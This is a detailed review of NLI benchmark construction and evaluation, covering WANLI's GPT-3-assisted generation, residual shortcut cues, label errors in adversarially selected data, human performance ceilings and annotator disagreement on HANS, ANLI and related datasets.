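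Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, tested whether this kind of selection helps on HANS. They trained models on some easy MNLI pairs and then on growing numbers of ambiguous or hard ones. With ambiguous pairs, RoBERTa-large started to do well on HANS at about 5% of the training data, but it lost this ability before it reached even 60% on MNLI. With hard pairs, it did well on both tests at about 25% of the data, but adding another 13% of the data undid the gain on HANS. They found no selection that worked for BERT-base. They suspect that a good selection is hard to find because MNLI has too few counterexamples to its shortcuts, in which case someone has to write new ones.

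### From a seed to a labelled pair

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI for five epochs and saved a copy of the model after each. For each label, they took the 25% of pairs with the highest variability as seeds. They left out the telephone conversations because GPT-3's imitations were so badly written that workers would have had to repair them. One seed is the entailment pair mentioned earlier about a 5% chance that a part is free of defects.

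For each seed, they looked for the four MNLI pairs with the same label that were most similar according to RoBERTa. To measure similarity, they compared the lists of numbers into which the model converts each pair, called C earlier. These were the four neighbours of the seed about defects:

- A source of funding is almost the only one in six states, so in the other 44 it is not.
- A place is less crowded in spring, autumn and winter, so it is most crowded in summer.
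- 5 percent of routes lose money, so 95 percent make a profit or break even.
- About 10 percent of households did not do something, so roughly 90 percent did.

Each pair goes from one part of a whole to the remainder. The pair about seasons has no numbers, so the match does not depend on the word "percent".

The way the output layer learns may explain why C groups pairs by reasoning. When the model trains on a pair with the correct label y, the row of W for that label changes by

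η (1 − p) C

where η is the learning rate and p is the probability the model gave to y. Two pairs with the same label and similar values of C therefore push this row in the same direction. In this sense, the model learns something similar from both.

The prompt contained the four neighbours and the seed, with the most similar pairs last, and an instruction to write another pair of sentences with the same relationship. A word before each hypothesis indicated the label: "Implication" for entailment, "Possibility" for neutral and "Contradiction" for contradiction. GPT-3 only had to continue a pattern, not solve an NLI problem. Liu and colleagues used Curie, the second-largest version of GPT-3, and had it write five new pairs for every seed. The seed about defects led to the pair about vacant and occupied seats, which makes the same step from 1 percent to the other 99.

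Many of the new pairs were useless. In 79,278 of them, the hypothesis just repeated the premise, and in 4,732, GPT-3 had copied a pair from the prompt. Liu and colleagues removed these and then wanted to keep the pairs that were most ambiguous to RoBERTa. They couldn't calculate ordinary variability, because the new pairs had no confirmed labels and had not been in the training data. Instead, they ran the five saved copies of the model on each new pair, calculated the standard deviation for every possible label and took the largest. They call this the estimated max variability:

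σ = max over labels y of SD( p₁(y), p₂(y), …, p_E(y) )

This is the calculation for an invented pair and three epochs:

| Label | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Contradiction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

For neutral, the differences from the mean are 0.35, −0.30 and −0.05. Their squares add up to 0.215, and √(0.215 / 3) = 0.27. This is the largest of the three values, so it is the pair's score.

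The score can be misleading. If people later label this pair a contradiction, its variability in the original sense is only about 0.04, and the pair is hard rather than ambiguous. Liu and colleagues checked the estimate on 3,928 MNLI pairs, comparing a model that had trained on them with one that had not. The correlation between true and estimated variability was 0.53, so one measure accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the other, though they describe the correlation as high.

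The researchers kept the highest-scoring half of the pairs, taking equal numbers for each intended label, and sent most of these to Mechanical Turk. The 62 workers who contributed had passed a qualification test that most applicants failed. Two workers saw each pair, and each worker could label it unchanged, make small changes before labelling it, or discard it.

| Step | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
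| Seeds from MNLI | 98,176 |
| New pairs in the right format | 372,404 |
| After removing copies and other obvious failures | 287,241 |
| More ambiguous half | 143,619 |
| Labelled by workers | 118,724 |
| Final dataset | 107,885 |

Liu and colleagues dropped a pair if either worker discarded it, which left 90.9% of the pairs. They kept a revision only if both workers had revised the pair, and revised pairs make up 3.54% of the dataset. They chose this rule because, in trials, workers who revised freely often simplified the pairs and brought back the familiar cues. When the two workers chose different labels for an unrevised pair, the researchers picked one at random, which limits the score even a perfect reader can reach.

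Although GPT-3 wrote WANLI's examples, nearly all the money still went to people. Generating the examples cost $678, while workers received 12 cents for each pair they reviewed, or about $28,500 for two reviews of every pair.

### Why WANLI has few contradictions

Only 15% of WANLI's pairs are contradictions, while 37% are entailments and 48% are neutral. The seeds and the filtered pairs had equal numbers of each intended label, so the imbalance arose because workers chose labels that differed from the intended ones. If the pairs that workers saw were still balanced, about 39,600 of them were meant to be contradictions. The final dataset has about 16,100 contradictions, so at most 41% of those pairs would have ended up with the intended label.

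Liu and colleagues think contradictions are harder for GPT-3 to imitate because it learned from text in which a sentence seldom contradicts the one before it. GPT-3 also imitated simple transformations better than abstract patterns. Using the intended labels without human review would therefore have added many errors to the dataset.

A model that has trained on the task can avoid the imbalance. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) adapted a much larger language model to MNLI's training set, which has equal numbers of each label. The model then wrote hypotheses and labels for new premises in 38 kinds of text, such as recipes and legal documents. Of the 684,929 pairs, 31% were contradictions. However, nobody checked the labels of the training pairs. In a sample of 490 pairs, the model's label matched the majority view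 of three of the researchers only 80% of the time.

### Results of training on WANLI

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on different training sets and compared the results on a range of tests. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent. In the row marked "partly replaced", WANLI replaces an equal number of random MNLI pairs.

| Training data | Pairs | HANS | ANLI | NLI Diagnostics | WANLI |
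|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.08 | 32.37 | 68.47 | 64.62 |
| MNLI and ANLI | 556,000 | 77.94 | 53.84 | 66.84 | 65.93 |
| MNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.00 | 36.78 | 71.64 | 75.26 |
| MNLI, partly replaced by WANLI | 393,000 | 83.10 | 36.46 | 71.01 | 75.49 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.28 | 41.12 | 72.73 | 75.40 |
| ANLI | 163,000 | 80.58 | 55.21 | 65.67 | 63.85 |
| ANLI and WANLI | 266,000 | 88.58 | 56.59 | 72.82 | 75.84 |

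A model trained on WANLI scored 11 points higher on HANS and 9 points higher on ANLI than one trained on MNLI, which has about four times as many training pairs. It also scored 2 to 29 points higher on the other six tests that were independent of both datasets.

The improvement on HANS is unlikely to come from luck or from a general shift towards one answer. Bhargava and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI several times with two different training programs and got average HANS scores of 80.0% and 82.1%, with standard deviations of 1 point or less. WANLI's 89.28% is well above both. Liu and colleagues don't give separate results for the two halves of HANS, but the halves are equal in size, so a model that averages 89.28% must get at least 78.6% on each, which it couldn't do by answering "entailment" to nearly everything.

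Adding MNLI to WANLI lowered the HANS score from 89.28% to 82.00%. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that more data doesn't help when most of it is easy to learn. MNLI may even do harm here, since nearly all of its pairs with complete word overlap support the overlap heuristic. On FEVER, however, adding MNLI raised accuracy slightly, from 70.1% to 70.8%.

RoBERTa did worse on ANLI's test set after training on WANLI (41.12%) than after training on ANLI itself (55.21%). Some of that difference may come from the cues in ANLI's hypotheses, which a model couldn't have learned from WANLI. Training on both datasets gave 56.59%, but with 3,200 test examples, the gain of 1.4 points over ANLI alone could be due to chance.

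Training on WANLI instead of MNLI lowered accuracy on MNLI's matched development set from 90.3% to 80.2%. Liu and colleagues argue that MNLI may be a poor measure of ability, given how well the same model did on other tests. That is reasonable, since some of the ten points may have depended on MNLI's cues. But WANLI's shortage of contradictions may also have lowered the score, because a third of MNLI's pairs are contradictions.

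The advantage over MNLI is not specific to RoBERTa, which had helped to select the pairs. Hosseini and colleagues trained T5, a family of language models from Google, in three sizes and measured accuracy in percent on ANLI's development set:

| Number of weights in T5 | Trained on MNLI | Trained on WANLI | Trained on ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 31.34 | 36.41 | 48.31 |
| 770 million | 40.22 | 48.03 | 63.62 |
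| 11 billion | 55.44 | 60.00 | 73.37 |

WANLI beat MNLI at every model size, by 4.6 points for the largest model and by 5 to 8 points for the others. Using a larger model made much more difference than changing the dataset.

### What could explain the gains

Liu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on parts of MNLI with as many pairs as WANLI:

| Training data (103,000 pairs) | HANS | ANLI | NLI Diagnostics |
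|---|---|---|---|
| Random MNLI pairs | 71.15 | 28.99 | 64.67 |
| Most ambiguous MNLI pairs | 74.93 | 32.68 | 65.03 |
| WANLI | 89.40 | 41.12 | 72.55 |

The WANLI figures for HANS and NLI Diagnostics differ a little from those in the main comparison. For another test, which combines four BIG-Bench tasks, the paper gives a WANLI figure of 85.2% in one place and 75.4% in another, so that result is less reliable. The MNLI figure is 64.7%, lower than either.

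Choosing ambiguous pairs instead of random ones accounts for 4 of the 18 points by which WANLI beats random MNLI pairs on HANS. The rest must come from something only the new pairs have, which could be GPT-3's more varied writing, the grouping of similar pairs in the prompt, the filter or the human labels. Liu and colleagues could not test these separately, for instance by choosing the prompt's examples differently or changing its wording, because each variant would have needed a new dataset with new human labels, so their results don't show which steps are worth copying.

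The workers' guidelines are another possible cause of the improvement on HANS. Under them, "if X, then Y" is neutral towards both X and Y, "X said that Y" is neutral towards Y, and "X knows that Y" entails Y. HANS tests all three constructions. MNLI's workers had no such rules, since they were writing hypotheses to fit a label. Some of the improvement may come from labelling these constructions consistently, which doesn't require a language model.

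### Cues that remain

WANLI has some of the known cues, but fewer than MNLI. Liu and colleagues repeated Gururangan and colleagues' test with fastText, after balancing the three labels so that guessing would get 33.3%. Using only the hypothesis, fastText got 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an equally large part of MNLI, so its advantage over guessing was about half as large on WANLI. FastText is a weak classifier, and a model like RoBERTa would probably detect more cues. Still, 41.6% is far below the 86% or more that BERT reached on the unfiltered model-written hypotheses in Proebsting and Poliak's study.

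WANLI's premises also contain cues to the label. A classifier that saw only the premise got 42.9%. MNLI avoids this by design, because workers wrote one hypothesis for each label for every premise. In WANLI, GPT-3 wrote the premise as well, after seeing examples that all had the same label. A dataset built this way needs a premise-only baseline as well as the usual hypothesis-only one.

Liu and colleagues then used a test by Gardner and colleagues to find words associated with particular labels. "Not" and "no" were cues in both WANLI and MNLI, but most of WANLI's other cues were new and harder to explain, such as "second" and "was". These new cues may come from the prompts, whose wording and examples differed by label. Similarity in meaning between the two sentences is also a weaker cue to the label in WANLI than in MNLI. In MNLI, neutral hypotheses tend to be closer to their premises than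 contradictions are, while in WANLI the two groups are almost indistinguishable by this measure.

GPT-3's writing may have other effects that accuracy scores don't measure. In WANLI, 46% of the places mentioned are in the United States, compared with 26% in MNLI.

### Whether model-written data strengthens shortcuts

A language model that has learned a shortcut may write examples that support it, and another model trained on those examples might rely on the shortcut more. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tested this with Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on MNLI to write new pairs and had it produce 1.8 million. They trained other copies as classifiers on 0 to 391,722 MNLI pairs, then trained these further on 18,020 to 73,080 pairs that were either model-written or from MNLI. They expected the model-written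 pairs to improve accuracy on MNLI and reduce it on HANS.

Only the classifier that started with 20,000 MNLI pairs clearly showed this pattern. The one that started with all of MNLI also got worse on HANS, but not steadily as the amount of new data grew. In most other settings, the classifiers did not become more reliant on the heuristic. Original MNLI pairs usually still helped performance on HANS more, or hurt it less, than model-written pairs did.

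To check that their experiment could detect a harmful dataset, Zhang and Pavlick also trained on model-written pairs selected so that every entailment had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS pairs where the overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. The ordinary model-written pairs were much less harmful.

Their word-overlap counts suggest why:

| | MNLI | Model-written pairs |
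|---|---|---|
| Entailments with complete overlap | 2,139 | 24,360 |
| Neutral pairs with complete overlap | 69 | 690 |
| Contradictions with complete overlap | 172 | 1,504 |
| Overlap pairs as a share of all pairs | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Entailments as a share of overlap pairs | 90% | 92% |

The language model wrote pairs with complete overlap more than twice as often as people did. But counterexamples were also more common, so the overlap heuristic was right about as often as it was on human-written pairs. The model's pairs were not filtered by ambiguity or labeled by people, so the study provides little evidence about WANLI's method. Still, they brought no improvement on HANS comparable to WANLI's, which suggests that having a model write the examples is not enough to weaken a shortcut.

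The difficulty of the new examples seems to matter more. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 10,000 SNLI pairs, then replaced up to 500 pairs of each label with pairs written by the same model. The simple pairs had one-sentence premises, and the complex pairs had four-sentence premises with hypotheses that depended on several parts of the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent on harder tests, which include ANLI and WANLI, and on easier ones, which include MNLI and FEVER.

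| Training data | Easier tests | Harder tests | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 79.63 | 59.62 | 65.98 | 58.10 | 55.38 |
| SNLI with simple model-written pairs | 83.29 | 58.81 | 68.88 | 58.14 | 53.43 |
| SNLI with complex model-written pairs | 82.24 | 60.87 | 69.34 | 60.28 | 57.42 |

Complex pairs helped on both the easier and the harder tests, while simple pairs helped only on the easier ones. The same approach raised the average score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the harder tests from 65.9% to 68.7%, but lowered that of Cohere's Command R from 59.5% to 58.2%.

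Stacey and colleagues also tried selecting difficult pairs from SNLI instead of writing new ones. Pairs the model was uncertain about raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the harder tests to 61.1%, even though the researchers disagreed with 24% of the labels in a sample. Pairs the model had got wrong did not help, and the researchers disagreed with 54% of the labels in a sample of those. This fits the data maps, in which ambiguous pairs are useful and hard ones are often mislabelled.

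On the harder tests, however, these newer models did best without fine-tuning. With a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini averaged 64.8% and Gemini 76.9%, more than any of the fine-tuned versions described above.

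## Checking the labels and measuring human accuracy

ANLI's development and test sets contain only examples that a model got wrong. Choosing examples this way also selects mislabeled ones, because a correct answer looks like an error when the label is wrong.

Suppose writers produce 1,000 examples and give 30 of them the wrong label. A model that misjudges 10% of examples will make 97 real errors on the 970 examples with correct labels. It will also judge 27 of the 30 mislabelled examples correctly, and these will look like errors too. Of the 124 apparent errors, 27 (22%) are therefore bad labels, although only 3% of the labels were wrong to begin with. A better model makes fewer real errors but runs into about as many bad labels:

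| Model's error rate | Real errors | Bad labels | Bad labels as a share of apparent errors | The same share after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 27 | 22% | 3% |
| 3% | 29 | 29 | 50% | 10% |
| 2% | 19 | 29 | 60% | 14% |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 75% | 25% |

These figures assume that the model is equally likely to misjudge an example whether its label is right or wrong. They also leave out the few mislabelled examples that the model misjudges. A similar effect may explain why Stacey and colleagues disagreed with 54% of the labels in a sample of SNLI pairs that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong.

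The last column shows what ANLI's checking procedure could achieve. If each verifier accepts a label with probability a, the example gets the two votes it needs with probability a²(3 − 2a). If verifiers accept 90% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones, the procedure keeps 97% of the real model errors and 10% of the bad labels. That is enough when the model is weak, but for a model with a 1% error rate, a quarter of the remaining examples would still have bad labels. The result would be worse if verifiers tended to make the same mistakes as writers.

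### Apparent and confirmed errors in ANLI

Nie and colleagues published the rates of both apparent and confirmed errors. The table gives them as percentages of all the examples people wrote in each round.

| Round | Apparent errors | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Confirmed share of apparent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68 | 18.33 | 11.35 | 62% |
| 2 | 16.59 | 8.07 | 8.52 | 49% |
| 3 | 17.47 | 8.60 | 8.87 | 49% |
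| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79 | 6.92 | 7.87 | 47% |

The results match the calculation's prediction. Between rounds 1 and 2, when RoBERTa replaced BERT, confirmed errors fell by more than half but unconfirmed ones fell by only a quarter. In the last two rounds, verifiers did not confirm about half of the apparent model errors. Some of the unconfirmed examples may have had correct labels that the verifiers misjudged, and others may have been ambiguous, so these figures don't directly measure how often writers were wrong.

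The labels that passed seem good. An expert read 500 development examples from each round and flagged 4% in round 1 and 3% in each of rounds 2 and 3 as ambiguous or debatable. A reader who got all of these wrong and everything else right would score 96% in round 1 and 97% in rounds 2 and 3.

Agreement statistics are less informative here. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Nie and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68 to 0.72 for the writers and the first two verifiers, about the same as for SNLI (0.70). But they calculated it on the development and test sets, after removing the examples whose labels the verifiers didn't support. For the same reason, the verifiers' 84–86% agreement with the writers doesn't measure human accuracy. An example needed support from at least two of three verifiers to be included, so this figure could not have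 been lower than 67%.

### Human accuracy on HANS

HANS avoids the selection problem, because McCoy and colleagues fixed the label of every template without using a model. The labels could still be wrong if the researchers misjudged a construction, so they asked three linguists to each label 114 pairs, one for every variation of the templates. The linguists got 97% right, which suggests that the labels are almost all correct.

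Workers on Mechanical Turk got 76% right on HANS, compared with 92% for workers from the same marketplace on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues recruited 200 people and included ten very easy pairs as a check, such as a sentence paired with itself or with its negation. They rejected the 105 who got at least one of these wrong. The remaining 95 spent an average of 8.9 seconds on each pair, while those rejected spent 4.2.

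The workers did about equally well on entailment pairs (75%) and non-entailment pairs (77%), while BERT got nearly all of the entailment pairs right and most of the non-entailment pairs wrong. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the three heuristics are unlikely to explain the human errors. That seems right on average, but inattention would also produce balanced errors. Someone who reads half of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest will get about 75% right for both labels.

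People misread some of these constructions even when they are paying attention. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment with the sentence "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some readers said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin, the mistake that the subsequence heuristic predicts. A model that scores 85% on HANS does better than hurried crowdworkers but still makes errors that a careful reader would avoid. A paper that compares a model to "human performance" on HANS should specify whether it means crowdworkers or careful readers.

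### How high a score on WANLI can go

When the two annotators of a WANLI example disagreed, no third person settled the dispute. Liu and colleagues chose one of the two labels at random, which limits the score that any model can be expected to reach.

Kappa for the pairs that neither worker had revised was 0.60. To turn this into ordinary agreement, we need to know how often two workers would agree by chance. In the test set, 37.2% of the labels are entailment, 47.9% are neutral and 14.9% are contradiction. If both workers used the labels in these proportions, then

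chance agreement = 0.372² + 0.479² + 0.149² = 0.39

actual agreement = 0.39 + 0.60 × (1 − 0.39) = 0.756

The workers therefore agreed on about 76% of the pairs and disagreed on 24%. A reader who gave the agreed label where it existed, and otherwise picked one of the two disputed labels, would be right about 88% of the time (75.6 + 24.4 / 2). This estimate assumes that workers agreed as often on the test set as on the whole dataset, which is likely because the split was random. It also ignores the 3.5% of pairs that workers revised.

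The real limit is probably lower, because two workers sometimes agree on a label that most people would reject. How much lower depends on how the disagreement is spread:

- Suppose that for every pair, 86% of workers would choose the same label and 14% another. Two workers would agree 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time, and the best possible reader would match the final label 86% of the time.
- Suppose instead that workers are unanimous on half of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. Two workers would agree 75% of the time, but the best possible reader would also be right only 75% of the time.

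A check by Liu and colleagues points towards the lower figure. Two of them separately labelled 80 of the disputed pairs and agreed on only 49%. The expected agreement would be about 76% if disagreement were spread evenly across pairs, and 50% if people were split evenly on each disputed pair. The sample is small, and the researchers may judge pairs differently from crowdworkers. Still, RoBERTa's best score on WANLI, 75.8%, may already be close to the limit.

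From the 80 pairs, Liu and colleagues also concluded that a third label would rarely correct a mistake, so they didn't collect one. Many of the disputed pairs are ambiguous. In one, the premise is that violent crime has dropped "by almost half", and the hypothesis is that it has not dropped by half. The hypothesis is true if "half" means exactly half and false if it means roughly half.

### Whether disagreement is noise

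Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, argued that disagreement of this kind is often part of the task. They had people rate pairs from five NLI datasets on a scale instead of choosing a label. Disagreements often persisted even with more ratings or more context for the raters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski concluded that models should predict the whole range of plausible human judgements.

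Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, tested this on a larger scale with ChaosNLI. They took about 1,500 development pairs from SNLI and 1,600 from MNLI for which only three of the original five labels agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. They couldn't use agreement to detect careless workers, since disagreement was what they wanted to study. Instead, they mixed in pairs on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and blocked anyone who got too many of these wrong. Here are three of the pairs, in shortened form:

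| Premise | Hypothesis | Five original labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. | A woman is listening to music. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| Adrin's hands cock back a pair of pistols. | Adrin is preparing to fire. | 2 entailment, 3 neutral | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |
| A person glides with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety with the parachute. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

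With more labels, annotators clearly agreed on the pairs about headphones and pistols, which showed that the original majority labels were misleading. They remained divided on the pair about the parachute. Overall, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These were only the most disputed pairs, so the changes amount to about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

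These changes affect comparisons between models and people. Nie, Zhou and Bansal had another 100 people label a sample of 200 pairs from each dataset. On the MNLI pairs, this group's majority view matched the original label 66% of the time and the new majority label 86% of the time. RoBERTa-large scored 67% on the original labels, about level with people, but 64% on the new ones, 22 points behind.

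The models they tested got about 90% of the pairs right when people agreed most on the label and around 50% when people agreed least, so selecting examples that models get wrong also favours pairs that people dispute. More recently, Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, had got "wrong", and found that all 40 were open to interpretation to some degree.

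However, people can also disagree when only one label is defensible. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a project in which people disagreed although typically only one label was correct. It attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. The headphones pair may be an example, since people have to think of another reason to wear headphones before they see that the hypothesis might be false.

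### Separating ambiguity from error

In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), including some of WANLI's makers, used WANLI's disputed pairs as starting points for AmbiEnt. Each of AmbiEnt's 1,645 pairs has every label that fits a plausible reading. The team prompted InstructGPT, a later OpenAI model, with disputed WANLI pairs and their nearest neighbours to write similar ones. Linguistics students labelled the results and, when a pair had more than one label, rewrote the ambiguous sentence once for each reading. About 35% of AmbiEnt's pairs are ambiguous.

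In one pair, the premise is "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis is that they are not a couple. Under the usual instructions to choose one label, five of nine crowdworkers chose neutral and four chose contradiction. When the premise said that the two were married to each other, all nine chose contradiction. When it said only that both were married, seven chose neutral. Across the ambiguous pairs, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.12 for the original sentences to 0.67 for those rewritten to remove the ambiguity.

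Liu, Wu and colleagues infer that much of the apparent disagreement between people is ambiguity that each person can recognise. Workers accepted 97% of the intended readings as possible, which supports this inference, but they also accepted 47% of the distractors, which were imperfect paraphrases made by machine translation. The sharp rise in kappa is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how readily workers accepted a reading as possible.

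Clearer instructions can also produce agreement, but they may do so by hiding an ambiguity. In WANLI's guidelines for workers, "When I was young, I was obsessed with the supernatural" entails that the speaker is no longer obsessed. The AmbiEnt paper treats nearly the same sentence as ambiguous, because the speaker could add that the obsession never ended. Both choices are reasonable, but a model that has learned one convention will lose points on a test that follows the other.

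In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues looked for a way to distinguish labelling mistakes from legitimate differences. Four annotators relabelled 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and explained each label. Two months later, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the same people judged all the explanations without knowing who had written them. A label counts as legitimate variation if the reason given for it is valid, and as an error if not. This takes a lot of work, since the 500 pairs needed 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgements. GPT-4 found the errors better than the other automatic methods did, but not as well as people. *EVADE* (2025) has language models generate and check the explanations instead.

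### Three ways to score a disputed pair

These views of disagreement lead to different scores. For the pair about John and Anna, a test could record any of the following:

| What the test records | Correct answer for this pair | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One label | Neutral, the majority choice | Accuracy |
| How people's choices are distributed | 56% neutral, 44% contradiction | Distance between the model's probabilities and people's choices |
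| Every label that fits a plausible reading | Neutral and contradiction | Exact match with the set |

Accuracy is the simplest measure, but it counts "contradiction" as wrong here, although four of nine people chose it. Merging neutral and contradiction, as in HANS, would remove this disagreement, since all nine answers would become non-entailment. It would not help with the parachute pair, where people were divided between entailment and neutral.

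Nie, Zhou and Bansal measured the distance between people's choices p and the model's probabilities q with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

distance = √[ ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ) ], with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. On the parachute pair, people split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. A model that gives entailment 98% and neutral 2% is at a distance of 0.51 from them, while a model that gives 55% and 45% is at 0.04. Both models answer "entailment", so they get the same accuracy on this pair.

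On the SNLI pairs, the best model's average distance from people's choices was 0.22. Giving all three labels equal probability would score 0.38, and two separate groups of people were 0.06 apart. On the MNLI pairs, no model did better than equal probabilities. Madaan and colleagues later found that larger models come closer to people's choices, but the gap is still much wider than the one between two groups of people.

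Liu, Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on WANLI, using both workers' labels, and the model predicted the exact set of labels for 43.6% of AmbiEnt's pairs. There are seven possible sets, so random guessing would get 14.3%. Crowdworkers' majority view was right for 89.7% of the ambiguous pairs they reviewed, but their task was easier because they saw the possible readings. Researchers still use AmbiEnt to test whether models can detect ambiguous pairs, as in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026).

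The best choice depends on the purpose of the test. HANS is meant to detect particular shortcuts, so each example needs a single defensible label, and asking linguists to check every template is a good safeguard. A test of how well models handle ordinary language would be less useful if its makers removed every ambiguous pair. WANLI could avoid scoring answers against a random choice between two workers' labels by counting either label as correct, or by reporting a separate score for the pairs on which the workers agreed.

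### Correcting labels after publication

Correcting a dataset's annotations can substantially change the measured accuracy of models. FOLIO, a related dataset that tests logical reasoning, pairs English sentences with translations into formal logic. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) rechecked FOLIO's 275 validation examples and found annotation errors in about 42.5% of them. These errors include faulty translations as well as wrong inference labels, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the 3–4% of examples flagged in ANLI. After the corrections, the measured accuracy of leading language models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points across the paper's two datasets.

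*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) corrected a test in which models choose the right meaning of a word in context. The best models now score about 95% on it, close enough together that a few wrong labels can change their order. A panel of models flagged suspicious examples, and three lexicographers independently reviewed each one. The researchers followed the majority view, changing 211 labels and removing 56 examples that had no good answer. They also released each reviewer's choices so that others can study the disagreements.

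Using models to find suspicious labels saves a lot of work, but it misses wrong labels that the models agree with. It can also inflate the models' scores, because reviewers mostly see examples where a correction would raise them. Anyone who corrects ANLI or WANLI this way should also have people review a random sample of the examples the models didn't flag.

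## Judging what a score shows about shortcut use

Even when every label in a test is correct, two models can reach the same accuracy in very different ways. On HANS, a model can score 50% without reading the sentences, either by always answering "entailment" or by always answering "non-entailment".

### Reading both halves of HANS

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tried to help models by adding an explicit description of each sentence's meaning. They used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom. For "The judge advised the scientist", the graph has a node for advising, linked to the judge as the adviser and the scientist as the person advised. They trained BERT-base on MNLI using the sentences, the graphs or both, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

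They report overall accuracy on HANS and how often each version answered "entailment". Since the two halves of HANS are equally large, these figures are enough to calculate the accuracy on each half:

entailment half = overall accuracy + share of "entailment" answers − 50%

non-entailment half = overall accuracy − share of "entailment" answers + 50%

In the table, the last two columns come from this calculation. All figures are percentages.

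| Input to BERT-base | MNLI | HANS overall | "Entailment" answers on HANS | Entailment half | Non-entailment half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84 | 52 | 94.7 | 97 | 7 |
| Graphs | 74 | 51 | 98.3 | 99 | 3 |
| Sentences, with graphs written out as text | 83 | 47 | 13.4 | 10 | 84 |
| Sentences, with graphs processed by a separate network | 84 | 49 | 13.1 | 12 | 86 |

Adding the graphs only moved the models from one nearly constant answer to the other. Accuracy on the non-entailment half rose from 7% to over 80%, but this was not a real improvement, and the overall scores changed little even though most of the models' answers had flipped.

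Min and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning it. Adding the graphs to its prompt raised its accuracy on HANS from 82% to 87%. They attribute the gain to the model answering "no" more often, which they think happens because the graphs exaggerate small differences between similar sentences.

Their counts show that the extra "no" answers on HANS were mostly correct. There were 1,759 of them, and the five-point gain on 30,000 pairs is about 1,500 more correct answers, so roughly 1,630 of the extra "no" answers were correct and 130 were wrong. Accuracy therefore rose by about 11 points on the non-entailment half and fell by about 1 point on the entailment half.

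On MNLI, however, the same change to the prompt lowered accuracy from 91% to 75%. GPT-4o gave 2,274 more "no" answers there, and by the same calculation about 1,900 of them were wrong, which is more than half the entailment pairs in the test. The entailments in HANS reuse the premise's words, so the graphs of the premise and hypothesis are usually similar. MNLI has more paraphrases, such as "everything you're looking for is available" and "everything can be found", whose graphs differ a lot. A model can therefore do well on both halves of HANS and still wrongly reject many entailments elsewhere, so it also needs a test on ordinary NLI pairs.

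### Training the same model more than once

A HANS score can also depend on randomness in training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent over the 100 runs.

| Test pairs | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
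|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | under 0.5 |
| HANS entailment: overlap | 93 | 96 | 98 | 1 |
| HANS non-entailment: overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| HANS non-entailment: subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| HANS non-entailment: constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |
| Subject-object swap only | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| Overlap with a prepositional phrase only | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |

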